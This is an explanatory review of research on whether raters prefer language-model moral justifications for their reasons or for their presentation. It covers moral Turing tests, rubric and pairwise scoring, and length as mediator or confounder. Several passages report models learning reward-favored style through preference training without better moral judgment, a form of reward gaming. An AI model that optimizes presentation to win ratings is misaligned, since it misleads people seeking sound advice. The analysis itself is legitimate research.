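# How Length, Fluency, Hedging and Confident Tone Affect Ratings of Moral Reasoning

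## How moral justifications are rated, and what presentation can add

A moral justification is the reasons someone gives for a moral verdict. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write one when a user asks whether to break a promise or report a colleague. Researchers have begun to compare these justifications with ones written by people, and in several comparisons raters have scored the models' justifications higher. Those ratings may reflect the reasons, the way they are presented, or both. Presentation includes length, wording, expressions of doubt and tone, all of which can change while the reasons stay the same.

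### Verdicts, justifications and the missing answer key

A verdict is the answer to a moral question, such as "it would be wrong to cancel", and a justification is the reasoning given for it. Justifications for opposite verdicts can be rated about equally good. For *MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025), one group of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for one side of 30 dilemmas, and a second group did the same for the opposite side. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 under the same scoring scheme, a difference well within chance. Thirty texts a side are too few to establish that the scheme is perfectly neutral, but a strong tilt toward one verdict would probably have shown. A justification can also be rated much higher than the choice it supports. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) describes this pattern in models, using stages of moral development borrowed from psychology to grade both.

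Matching popular verdicts is therefore weak evidence of good reasoning. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) draws a comparison with mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplication always makes a number larger.

In mathematics, a grader can at least check the final answer against a key. In *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of how researchers evaluate the moral competence of language models, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that most moral problems, other than extreme cases, have no such key because reasonable people disagree about them. An evaluator could pool many people's views and treat the result as correct, but different pooling methods give different results, and there is no decisive reason to prefer one method. The pooled views may also be inconsistent with each other.

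Even where people agree on the verdict, an answer key would leave most of the reasoning unrated. Nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong to rob a stranger at gunpoint, but we can't use that agreement to rank two explanations of why. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) divides moral reasoning into four abilities: identifying the morally relevant facts, turning them into considerations, weighing those considerations against each other, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. A person or a trained system has to judge how well a text does these things.

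### Three ways to score a justification

The simplest way to rate a moral justification is to score it on a scale. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had GPT-4 answer them too. One group of participants rated pieces of advice from 1 (not useful at all) to 7 (extremely useful) without knowing the source. A scale gives every text a number, but raters who find a text equally useful may score it differently.

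Asking raters to choose between two texts avoids that problem. Meincke and colleagues showed a second group both answers to the same dilemma, in random order, and had them pick the more useful one. The method goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who observed in the 1920s that people compare two things more reliably than they rate one thing on its own.

Researchers usually turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each source a strength and assumes that the chance of source A beating source B depends only on the difference between their strengths, *a* and *b*:

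P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

In this model, two answers of equal strength each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a difference of 0.4 gives the stronger one about a 60% chance. Kilov and colleagues applied the model to the choices of 590 people, who compared answers from six language models and from members of the public. They asked each rater five separate questions, such as which answer better identified the morally important features and which better combined its reasons into a conclusion. On average, 72% of the raters in a comparison sided with the majority. This shows less agreement than it may seem to, because with eight raters per comparison, the minimum in the design, coin tosses would produce an average majority of about 64%.

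The third instrument is a rubric, a list of criteria for judging an answer. For *MoReBench*, 53 people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. One criterion might be that the answer names everyone affected. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a grader decides whether the answer meets it. An answer scores 100 if it meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones, and 0 if it does the reverse.

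A rubric makes graders look at content, but it only partly protects ratings from the influence of style. Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so Chiu and colleagues also report a length-adjusted score, which is the original score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average length of a model's answers in characters. An average of 2,000 characters therefore halves the score. About 13% of the criteria concern how clearly the answer sets out its reasoning, which borders on presentation. Raters who like a text overall also tend to give it higher marks on individual criteria, a bias known as the halo effect.

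The wording of the rubric also affects scores. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the human-written rubrics in *MoReBench* broke the benchmark's own requirement of generality. When they rewrote those rubrics to comply, the models' scores rose by 18.4 points on average, with no change to the answers.

It is still unclear whether rubrics or choices measure quality better. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers use both methods on the same 30 legal tasks, with answers that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. The choices closely reproduced the intended ranking, with a mean rank correlation of 0.908, compared with only 0.150 for the rubric scores. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading written legal answers, objects that the three levels differed on every dimension at once, whereas real answers tend to be strong in some places and weak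 in others, which is the kind of difference rubrics are meant to record. Choices have a more basic problem for moral justifications, because a choice alone doesn't show whether the rater preferred a text for its reasons or its prose.

### Who does the rating

Most human raters in this research are members of the public whom researchers recruit and pay through online platforms, though some studies use philosophers, clergy or other experts. Developers also use records of which of two answers a person chose as better, called preference data, to train and compare language models. Often they first train a reward model on these data to predict which answer people will prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. If the raters favored a certain style, the language model may learn that style along with whatever else they valued.

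A language-model judge is a language model that researchers use to score answers or pick the better of two. Zhu and Lazar describe having such judges score answers against a rubric as standard for open-ended answers. Chiu and colleagues used one for *MoReBench* after checking it against people. Two human experts agreed well on which criteria an answer met (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When the judge's decisions were compared with an expert's, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was about 76 out of 100.

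Judges of this kind can also supply the training signal directly. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) at Google DeepMind had a small model write eight arguments about each of a set of dilemmas from classic novels. The same model then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, for 56 judgments per prompt, and training favoured the winners. They chose this design because no mechanical rule can verify a moral justification, but they warned that the training may select for how arguments sound.

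### The same reasons in different words

An argument's presentation has several features. Length is the number of words or characters. Fluency is how easily a text reads, including its grammar, spelling, word choice and flow. A hedge is a phrase, such as "perhaps" or "I think", that marks the writer's uncertainty. A caveat is a stated condition, exception or opposing consideration. Confident tone is wording that presents a claim as settled or the writer as an authority.

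Suppose someone has promised to help a friend move house, gets a concert ticket for the same afternoon, and asks whether it would be wrong to cancel. The plain answer below gives two reasons, the friend's reliance and the promise, and all the other versions include both.

| Version | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | It would be wrong to cancel. Your friend is relying on you and cannot find anyone else today, and you gave your word. | 23 |
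| Longer | It would be wrong to cancel on your friend today. Your friend is relying on you to come and help, and at this late stage your friend cannot find anyone else who could take your place. You also gave your word that you would be there, and giving your word means that you made a promise. | 56 |
| Less fluent | It would be wrong to cancel. You're freind is relying on you and cant find nobody else today, and you gave you're word. | 23 |
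| Hedged | I think it would probably be wrong to cancel. Your friend is relying on you and cannot find anyone else today, and you gave your word. | 26 |
| With a caveat | It would be wrong to cancel. Your friend is relying on you and cannot find anyone else today, and you gave your word. It would be different if you had fallen ill. | 32 |
| Confident | It would, without any question, be wrong to cancel. Your friend is relying on you and cannot find anyone else today, and you gave your word. | 26 |

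The longer version more than doubles the word count without adding a reason. If raters score it higher, they show a length bias, a preference for the longer text that its content does not explain. The caveat is harder to classify because it leaves both reasons intact but also tells the reader when the verdict would no longer hold. A rater who gives credit for that may be responding to substance. A hedge adds no such information about the case, so studies that count both "perhaps" and "unless you are ill" as cautious language will mix hedges with caveats.

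The hedged and confident versions have the same length and give the same reasons, differing only in how sure the writer sounds. A rater who rewards one has no obvious reason to reward the other. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) measures the language of moral explanations on a single scale, with positive values for assertive wording and negative values for hedged wording.

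Real texts do not always fit on a single scale from hedged to assertive. As De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained their model, "must" and "should" became much more common in its arguments, by about one standard deviation, or about a quarter of one after adjusting for answer length. The more tentative "may" and "might" also became more common, while concessions beginning with "though" or "even if" became rarer. On a single scale, the first two changes would partly cancel out, and the third would not be measured separately.

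Presentation may bias ratings in more than one direction. Hedges and caveats make a text longer, so a rater who likes both length and confidence will favor a long, cautious answer for its length but mark it down for its caution. Depending on which effect is stronger, presentation could raise or lower the rating of a model's answer, and equalizing presentation could shrink or widen the gap between two sources.

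### What evaluations have measured so far

Until recently, few researchers had data on how moral justifications are rated. Snoswell and colleagues found 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that tested the ethical competence of language models. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 (75%) compared those verdicts with a reference answer, a practice Snoswell and colleagues argue against. Only 33 (48%) asked the models for justifications, and 27 (39%) evaluated the quality of the reasoning.

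Nearly all of those 27 relied on human assessment, typically by experts or paid members of the public who judged qualities such as coherence and completeness. Snoswell and colleagues find this understandable because moral reasoning is hard to evaluate, but they want justifications to be more than "appealing verbiage" that resembles a human argument. They recommend breaking a justification into steps and comparing each step with the work of human experts. This would also help limit the effect of style, which can sway a rating most when the rating rests on a single overall impression.

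Seven of the papers (10%) used some form of moral Turing test, in which raters who do not know the source try to tell human moral responses from machine ones or say which are better. In the comparative version, raters only compare the responses' moral quality. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran one with 286 American adults. The human responses were the best of a batch written by university undergraduates, and GPT-4 wrote the machine ones. For each of ten pairs, raters answered ten questions, such as which response they agreed with more, by choosing A, B or no preference.

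One pair concerns a man who holds a passerby at gunpoint to get money for drugs. Both texts call the act wrong. The student writes that the man hurt an innocent person and had bad intentions from the start. GPT-4's text refers to a violation of the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy" and adds that the robbery perpetuates a cycle of addiction. The difference is probably partly better reasons and partly similar reasons in a more educated voice. GPT-4's texts were also longer, even though the researchers had told it to stay under 600 characters. They averaged 405 characters, a quarter more than the students' 324.

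The published reply *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025) attributes the gap in ratings between the two sets of justifications to style. The ratings alone cannot confirm this, because the justifications in every pair differed in both reasons and presentation. Finding out how much of the gap would remain if the presentation were equal requires a study that holds either the reasons or the presentation constant.

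## Why model justifications score above human ones: two explanations

Three philosophers, Allen, Varner and Zinser, proposed the comparative moral Turing test in 2000 to fix a flaw in the ordinary version. A machine passes the ordinary test only if judges can't tell its answers from a person's, so it can fail by giving noticeably better ones. It passes the comparative test if judges find its answers at least as good morally as the human ones. GPT-4 passed the comparative test in a study by Aharoni and colleagues, who knew of no earlier systematic attempt to run either test.

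One explanation is that raters preferred GPT-4's justifications because its reasons were better. The other is that raters were responding to length, vocabulary and polish, and would have rated the students' reasons just as highly if they had been written in the same style. Both could be partly true, so the disagreement is about how much each contributes.

### The experiment behind the dispute

The human texts came from 68 students in an introductory philosophy course, who explained in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. Five of the acts cause harm, such as shooting a dog, and five only break a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Two trained raters then picked the best student text for each act. A text had to be at least 150 characters long, answer the question and give at least one moral reason. The raters also scored its quality and how far they agreed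 with it. The researchers did not select among GPT-4's answers in this way but kept its first one each time.

The researchers also tried to present both sets of answers similarly. They set the 600-character limit because GPT-4's original answers were much longer than the students'. The model's answers were still a quarter longer on average, so the researchers varied the line spacing to make the difference less visible. They corrected grammatical errors in both sets, partly with Grammarly, and cut phrases such as "In my opinion".

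Cutting those phrases mostly changed GPT-4's texts, because almost all of its answers began with one. The edit would have raised GPT-4's ratings if readers mark down verdicts presented as mere opinion, or lowered them if readers like the modesty. The experiment didn't include unedited versions for comparison, so we can't tell which happened.

The researchers did not tell the 286 raters at this stage that a machine had written any of the text. When asked who they thought had written it, 153 raters said undergraduates and only seven named a non-human source. Attitudes toward AI can therefore explain very little of the result.

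A rater's score on each of the ten questions runs from −10, if they chose GPT-4's text in every pair, to +10, if they always chose the student's. "No preference" counts as zero.

| Question | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Who is more intelligent? | −3 | −2.96 |
| Who is more rational? | −2 | −2.40 |
| Which response do you agree with more? | −2 | −2.10 |
| Who is more trustworthy? | −1 | −1.54 |
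| Who is more virtuous? | −1 | −1.17 |
| Who is fairer? | −1 | −1.12 |
| Who is the better person? | −1 | −1.08 |
| Who is more compassionate? | 0 | 0.01 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for compassion. The two remaining questions, about bias and emotion, also had medians of zero and showed no significant difference.

Most raters favored GPT-4's text, but typically by a modest margin. Averaged over the ten questions, the median score was −1.40. A rater who always picked a side and ended up at that score would have chosen GPT-4's text 57% of the time. The reported effect size, *r* = −0.64, is large by the usual conventions, but it is the test statistic (−10.88) divided by the square root of the number of raters, and it mostly reflects how consistently raters leaned the same way.

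### GPT-4o against a newspaper ethicist

Students in a first philosophy course are a fairly weak comparison group, even after selection. Dillion and colleagues (2025) used two others in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. The first was a representative sample of Americans, whom they compared with an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 US adults rated the model's explanations as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than the human ones, and agreed with them slightly more often.

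In the second study, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, Appiah's column, which Meincke and colleagues also used. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but not significantly different in nuance.

The result for nuance is only weak evidence against a general preference for one text. Raters with such a preference might have scored that text higher on every question, and these raters apparently did not. But the other advantages were slight too, and when several small differences are tested, one of them can easily fall short of significance by chance.

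Dillion and colleagues also found that GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which could account for some but not all of its higher ratings. Positive language is mostly a matter of tone. Moral language is harder to classify, because a sentence that mentions a friend's trust may both add to the count of moral words and give the reader a reason.

The comparison with Appiah makes the result more striking, but it also makes it less clear what the ratings measure. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that someone reading quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah reached after long thought. Marcus thinks it is wrongheaded to trust the average judgment of casual online raters over Appiah's. If Marcus is right, the ratings are weak evidence that GPT-4o's reasons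 were better. They also don't establish that its style persuaded the raters, since the raters may have preferred simpler reasoning or a verdict closer to their own.

Christian Terwiesch, one of Meincke's co-authors, told Scientific American that the appeal of a model's advice is hard to separate from its delivery, because a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that the advice is good. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Terwiesch's team gave GPT-4 a sample of the columnist Appiah's writing to bring their styles closer for the comparison. The team found no significant difference in perceived value.

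### The case for better reasons

Much of the support for the first explanation comes from the design of the 2024 experiment. The raters didn't know that a machine was involved. The students' texts were the best of a large batch, while GPT-4's were first attempts. Correcting the grammar removed an advantage that language models nearly always have over students, and the character limit removed most of their advantage in length. GPT-4 still came out ahead on seven of the ten questions.

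The ratings also varied by question. If GPT-4's prose had improved the raters' overall impression of its texts, compassion scores should have risen along with those for intelligence and virtue, but the mean score for compassion was almost exactly zero. The raters seem to have distinguished between qualities, which counts against a simple halo effect. Style could still explain the ratings in another way, because formal wording may make a writer sound clever but not kind.

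GPT-4's advantage was larger for the harmful acts (a median score of −0.90 on a scale from −5 to +5) than for the breaches of convention (−0.40). There is more to explain about why it is wrong to rob someone than about why it is wrong to eat with one's fingers in a restaurant, so a writer with better reasons has more room to show it. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have given more impartial and nuanced justifications for the harmful acts. If the advantage came only from polish, it should have been about the same for both groups, provided that the justifications were equally polished. But GPT-4 may have used phrases about rights and autonomy more often for the harmful acts, since they fit a robbery better than a breach of convention.

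In the published example, a robbery at gunpoint, the two answers also differ in substance. GPT-4's answer is that the robber was wrong to use "force and intimidation" to threaten the victim's life, which is what the scenario describes. The student's answer is based partly on an invented detail, that the victim was "hard-working", which has little to do with why armed robbery is wrong. A careful reader could prefer GPT-4's answer for that reason alone, even if someone rewrote it in plainer language.

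If model justifications do contain better reasons, the breadth of the training data is a plausible source. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Scientific American that a person can learn from only so many books and social experiences, while a language model "basically knows the Internet". This seems reasonable for short, common dilemmas. A model trained on thousands of discussions of theft and lying should be able to list the main considerations, and many students writing a few sentences for a survey will leave some out.

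The human answers limit what the comparison can establish. The ten answers came from beginners, who probably wrote them without much effort, and they could only be selected from what the students had submitted, so a model could score higher without especially good moral reasoning.

The small number of texts is a more serious problem. With 286 raters, we can be confident that similar raters would again prefer GPT-4's side of these ten pairs, but we know much less about which side they would prefer in ten other pairs. One or two weak student texts could account for much of such a small margin. The study by Dillion and colleagues is more reassuring because it used 50 dilemmas and a professional opponent, but it found only a slight advantage, and the wording differed there too.

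### The case for style

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* appeared in November 2025 in *Scientific Reports*, which had also published the original experiment. The newer paper's abstract only summarizes what Aharoni's team did and found, and gives no result to support the title, so other evidence is needed to argue that style explains the higher ratings.

After collecting the ratings in the original study, the researchers told the raters that a chatbot had written one text in each pair and asked them to identify it. Four in five were right more than half the time. When asked how the texts had differed, 70% mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length, but only 40% mentioned the variety of reasons. Grammar was mentioned by 37%, even though the researchers had corrected it. Their attempts to even out the presentation had evidently left differences that most raters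 could see.

The raters may have noticed these differences without being swayed by them, though. They answered after they knew about the chatbot, and they were asked how the texts differed, not why they had preferred one. Aharoni and colleagues themselves treat the answers as after-the-fact explanations.

Length is unlikely to explain the whole result. GPT-4's texts ran from 331 to 467 characters and the students' from 192 to 560, so at least one student text was longer than anything GPT-4 wrote. Someone could check whether GPT-4's advantage was larger in the pairs where its text was much longer than the student's, but ten pairs would give only a rough answer.

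*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* examines whether models can produce impressive moral language without reasoning to match. The researchers gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the case of Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug to save his dying wife. Language-model judges then sorted the more than 600 answers into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People reason from punishment and self-interest at the lowest stages, from social expectations and rules at the middle ones, and from abstract principles such as universal rights at the highest. The judges placed 86% of the models' answers in Stages 5 and 6. Only about a fifth of human adults reason mainly at those two stages, while about half reason mainly at Stage 4.

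The average stage barely varied by dilemma, from 5.28 for a case of stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. People, by contrast, tend to shift between stages from one kind of problem to another. Some models also showed a gap between high-stage justifications and lower-stage choices, which the researchers call moral decoupling. They conclude that the models have learned the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally lies behind it, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

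In the same study, the best predictors of a high stage were semantic density (roughly, the amount of meaning per word) and sentence complexity, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.55. Coherence added no predictive power once the other measures were included. Graders meant to judge the type of reasoning may therefore be influenced by how sophisticated the prose is. But answers could also be denser and more complex because they contain more considerations, and we can't distinguish between these explanations from correlations alone.

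The charge of ventriloquism is harder to support. The models' reasons may have varied even though their stage stayed constant, since an answer about a right to life and another about the trust behind a promise can both count as Stage 5. Moral decoupling affected only some models, and across all models justifications and choices were fairly strongly associated (a Cramér's V of 0.61, where 0 is no association and 1 a perfect one). All the judges were themselves models that had learned from human preferences and may rate the same language highly. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what developers train models to produce, which could make the finding circular. They reply that generous grading would not by itself create a mismatch between an answer's reasoning and its choice.

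The first explanation could still be right even if every model were a ventriloquist, repeating moral reasons it doesn't understand, because it concerns the quality of the written reasons, and a copied reason can still be good. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) similarly argues that a model's lack of concern for the truth doesn't matter if readers judge its advice by the reasons it gives. Moral decoupling would be a good reason not to trust a model's decisions, but it does little to explain why raters liked its justifications.

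The more worrying possibility is that readers don't judge the reasons very closely. Landes and colleagues had people discuss everyday moral dilemmas with a language model that gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons changed people's minds no more than giving none, while absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. People seem to have checked that the advice was not ridiculous and then deferred to it. If the raters in the moral Turing tests read the same way, they would accept any text with passable reasons and choose between two such texts based on other features. The comparison is inexact because Landes's participants knew they were dealing with a model and could change their own verdicts, whereas Aharoni's were comparing two texts they believed people had written.

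### What models learn from preference data

Training on preference data gives the second explanation a cause. Suppose the people who supply the data choose partly on the strength of the reasons and partly on the presentation. In the Bradley–Terry model, the strength of an answer would then be the sum of two parts:

strength = reasons + presentation

Preference data record only which answer won, so a reward model learns to predict the combined effect of reasoning and style. During training, a language model can raise its score by improving either one. Better reasoning may be hard to learn because it depends on understanding the case. A more confident tone or a richer moral vocabulary is easier to learn because it works in almost any answer. The model may also learn to write longer answers, since the longer of two answers tends to win in preference data.

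New raters with similar tastes will probably prefer the finished model's answers, because the developers have in effect already optimized those answers for people like them. A blind comparison doesn't remove this bias, because it comes from the raters' tastes rather than their beliefs about who wrote the text. On this argument, we should expect GPT-4 to do roughly as well as it did in a comparative moral Turing test even if training had not improved its moral reasons at all.

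*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* applies the argument to moral language. Answers that invoke human rights, universal principles and the avoidance of harm tend to earn high rewards, so models learn to use that language for moral dilemmas. Consistent with this, models tuned for programming had a sparser moral vocabulary than general-purpose ones. But the type of training did not have a statistically significant effect on the paper's main measure, the stage of the answers (*p* = 0.065).

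*Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025) also compares ordinary writing by people and by models, looking at grammar, vocabulary and rhetoric. The differences were larger for instruction-tuned models, which have had further training in how to respond to users, than for base models, which have only learned to predict text. Something in the later training therefore pushes models away from normal human style. The cause may be the preference data, but instruction tuning also involves example answers for the model to imitate, which could have the same effect.

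De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues observed the process more directly in the small model that judged its own moral arguments. They tracked 101 features of wording and layout. Half of the features that changed consistently across three training runs were significantly associated with the reward, and 82% of those moved in the direction the reward favored. The model's moral judgment did not improve. Its accuracy in picking the right moral for a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. In tests based on everyday disputes, it sided with whoever was telling the story, whichever side that was, about as often as before (45.3% and 44.0%).

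When the judge in this experiment compared pairs of arguments written by people, it chose the one that human raters had scored higher in 78.5% of the pairs where it gave a consistent answer. When it compared the model's own arguments, its overall preferences followed its judgments of how well an argument dealt with other views much more closely than its judgments of rhetoric. So a reward can apparently track what looks like substance and still teach the model a style. No human rated the trained model's arguments, so we don't know whether people would have liked them.

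The argument from preference training has a gap, however, because raters also reward good reasons, at least some of the time, and training will reinforce those too. A student whose teachers reward both clear thinking and neat handwriting may improve at both, and high marks won't show which improved more. Preference training explains why people like what models write, and it gives us grounds to suspect that presentation raises the ratings, particularly in morality, where reasons are hard to judge. But we can't infer from it how much of the ratings presentation accounts for.

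### What should happen when the presentation is equal

The two explanations lead to different predictions about how Aharoni's raters would score texts they have not yet seen. An editor could rewrite each student's reasons in GPT-4's style and at GPT-4's length, and rewrite GPT-4's reasons the way a student would put them. With the originals, this would give four kinds of justification.

| Reasons | Presentation | Rating if only reasons matter | Rating if only presentation matters |
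|---|---|---|---|
| Student's | Student's | Lower | Lower |
| Student's | GPT-4's | Lower | Higher |
| GPT-4's | Student's | Higher | Lower |
| GPT-4's | GPT-4's | Higher | Higher |

The original experiment compared only the first and last rows, where both explanations predict the same result. Their predictions differ in the middle rows. If the reasons explain the gap, GPT-4's reasons should keep their advantage when written in a student's prose. If the presentation explains it, the students' reasons should score as well as GPT-4's once they are equally polished.

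Presentation seems more likely to explain part of GPT-4's advantage than all or none of it. Suppose GPT-4's answer has an advantage of 0.4 in the Bradley–Terry model, so it wins about 60% of the time. If 0.3 of that comes from presentation, GPT-4 would win about 52% of the time once presentation was equal. If only 0.1 does, it would still win about 57%. Distinguishing 52% from 57% takes many comparisons, preferably across many different texts, so a small study's finding that the advantage is "no longer significant" would fit either case.

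The gap could also grow. If some feature of GPT-4's writing puts readers off, such as a formal tone that sounds cold, then equalizing the presentation would raise the ratings of its reasons. The zero for compassion makes this somewhat more plausible.

Equalizing the vocabulary should also affect GPT-4's lead differently from question to question. If raters inferred intelligence from formal vocabulary, its lead on the intelligence question, the largest of the ten, should shrink the most. If the reasons persuaded raters, its lead on agreement should shrink less. And if GPT-4's justifications really had more substance on the harmful acts, its larger advantage on those acts should remain after the rewriting.

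Some studies have compared human and model justifications that were more alike in presentation. One is Meincke's comparison with Appiah. Another, *A moral Turing test* (2026), reports no overall preference between human and model justifications in how much people agreed with them. Such results lean toward the second explanation, but these studies also used different models, dilemmas and human writers from Aharoni's experiment, so presentation may not explain why the results differed.

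All these predictions assume that an editor can change the presentation without changing the reasons. Aharoni and colleagues doubt that this is always possible, because readers use word choice to work out what a text means and hence how good it is. For example, replacing GPT-4's phrase "right to safety and personal autonomy" with "he hurt an innocent man" makes the text plainer but also removes the claim that the victim had a right. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that future studies match length more closely, or avoid prose by having people and models express their moral responses in pictures.

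## The view that presentation is part of a good justification

Aharoni and colleagues' doubt about separating style from content is mainly practical. A third view of the high ratings is that even a perfect separation would be a mistake, because some of what researchers call presentation helps make a justification good. If so, an editor who equalizes presentation may remove part of a real difference in quality, and raters who gave GPT-4 credit for a clear, full and careful answer may have been right.

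### What clarity, length and caution can add

A justification should give its reader grounds for accepting a verdict. The philosopher Siegel (2023) argues in *Arguing with Arguments* that an argument is good in this sense to the extent that its reasons warrant belief in its conclusion. Readers can judge this only after working out what the reasons are, and vague or muddled writing makes that harder. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017), a survey of theories of good argument, therefore calls clarity a prerequisite for persuading people by logic. It defines clarity as correct, mostly unambiguous language without unnecessary complexity or digression, so by this definition padding makes a text less clear.

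This defense of clarity weakens once a reader can follow the reasons, because smoother prose then does little to make them easier to test. Nobody would misunderstand the earlier answer about the broken promise because of "freind" or "you gave you're word", so a rater can't use this argument to justify marking it down for those errors.

Length can be defended because covering more considerations takes more words. Wachsmuth and Werner (2020) note in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* that another research group's 36-word limit on arguments avoided length bias but also prevented deeper reasoning. The answer about the promise needs 32 words to give just two reasons and one exception.

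Caveats and hedges can also be part of the reasoning. Hitchcock's *The Significance of Informal Logic for Philosophy* lists modal qualifiers and rebuttals among the components philosophers have added to the traditional picture of an argument as premises and a conclusion. A rebuttal, such as the caveat about falling ill, states when the conclusion would not hold. A modal qualifier, such as "probably", indicates how strongly the reasons support the conclusion. "It would probably be wrong to cancel" may correctly indicate that the reasons are not decisive, but "probably" would be out of place in a verdict on robbing a stranger at gunpoint. If hedges deserve credit for accuracy, they should raise the rating of an answer to a hard question and lower the rating of an answer to an easy one.

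### Logical and rhetorical merit

Philosophers of argument have long distinguished how well an argument supports its conclusion from how well it persuades. Blair (2002), in *The Relationships Among Logic, Dialectic And Rhetoric*, uses three standards. The logical standard is whether the grounds make it rational to accept the position, the dialectical standard is whether the arguer has dealt with questions and objections, and the rhetorical standard is how well the argument achieves its purpose with its audience. Researchers still use this division when they have language models judge arguments, as in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026).

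Blair argues that the logical and dialectical standards depend on each other, because the grounds for a claim don't adequately support it if the arguer can't adequately answer a legitimate objection. This helps the third view, because sentences that answer a serious objection are then part of the substance of a justification, even if they make it much longer or more cautious.

Rhetorical success has no such necessary connection with logic. Blair's example is Mark Antony's speech in *Julius Caesar*, in which Antony keeps the crowd thinking about Caesar's generosity so that they forget his ambition. An argument can also fail rhetorically by dealing with objections so thoroughly that the audience loses interest. Experiments are needed to find out how often good arguments are also persuasive.

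Which standard should take priority depends on the argument's purpose. A defense lawyer addressing a jury has a duty to be persuasive, while philosophy journals tolerate clumsy writing if the argument is strong. Blair thinks that someone deciding whether to accept a conclusion should go by the logical and dialectical standards. Anyone who asks a language model for moral advice is in roughly that position, so on the third view, not everything raters like can count as a merit.

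Raters may find the standards hard to keep apart. *Rhetoric, Dialectic and Logic*, a reply to Blair's later work on the subject, rejects any strict division between the three fields. When Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts score 304 posts from online debates, the scores for cogency (how well the premises support the conclusion) and persuasive effect correlated at 0.81. The better-reasoned posts may have been more persuasive, but each expert gave both scores, so a halo effect could also have inflated the correlation.

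### Two paths from source to rating

The third view matters most for how researchers deal with length. Suppose a model's justifications are longer than people's and get higher ratings, and we want to know how much of the difference comes from better reasons. Length could be involved in two ways:

- **Through the reasons:** source → reasons → length → rating
- **Directly:** source → length → rating

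A model's answer may be longer because it includes more considerations, and raters may score it higher because it is fuller. Length is then a mediator, a factor through which better content produces a better rating. But if the model writes at length regardless of content and raters like long answers, length is a confounder, because it differs between the sources and affects the rating without reflecting any difference in reasons.

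Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, explain why the two cases need opposite treatment. Controlling for a variable on a confounding path removes bias, but controlling for a mediator, they write, "will block the very effect we want to estimate". They also describe a case that applies here if raters care only about reasons and ignore length. Longer answers would still tend to contain more reasons, so controlling for length would partly control for reasons too and make the model's advantage look smaller than it is.

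Suppose the model's answer wins about 60% of comparisons, a Bradley–Terry advantage of 0.4, and correcting for length halves that advantage to 0.2, or a win rate of about 55%. The corrected figure is the right measure of the model's better reasons if the extra length was only a habit. But if the extra length came entirely from additional reasons, the right figure is still 60%, and the correction has removed half of a real advantage. The ratings and word counts could be identical in both cases, so they are not enough to determine which figure is right.

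Research on chatbots has often assumed the direct path. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), on training reward models, includes a causal diagram with length as a confounding factor. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) warns that longer answers "can look better without being better". That is possible, but a correlation between length and ratings doesn't establish it. Wachsmuth and Werner tried to predict the experts' overall scores, which ran from 1 to 3, for the 304 debate posts. Their program was off by 0.36 points on average when it used only counts of characters, words, sentences and similar units, and the ratios between them. It was off by 0.39 when it used the posts' words and phrases, and by 0.45 when it always guessed the average score. They accept that quality "may require some words" but conclude that the scores contain a length bias. The result would look the same if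 the better posts were longer because their writers had more to say.

Experiments can run into the same difficulty. In the *JudgmentBench* study of legal answers, the answer intended to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the human comparisons, and the lawyers chose the intended better answer in about 67%. Yang and colleagues then reversed the lengths and had lawyers judge pairs they had seen before. They explain that this still did not isolate length bias, because longer answers may contain more useful analysis and rewriting an answer to a new word count may change its quality in other ways.

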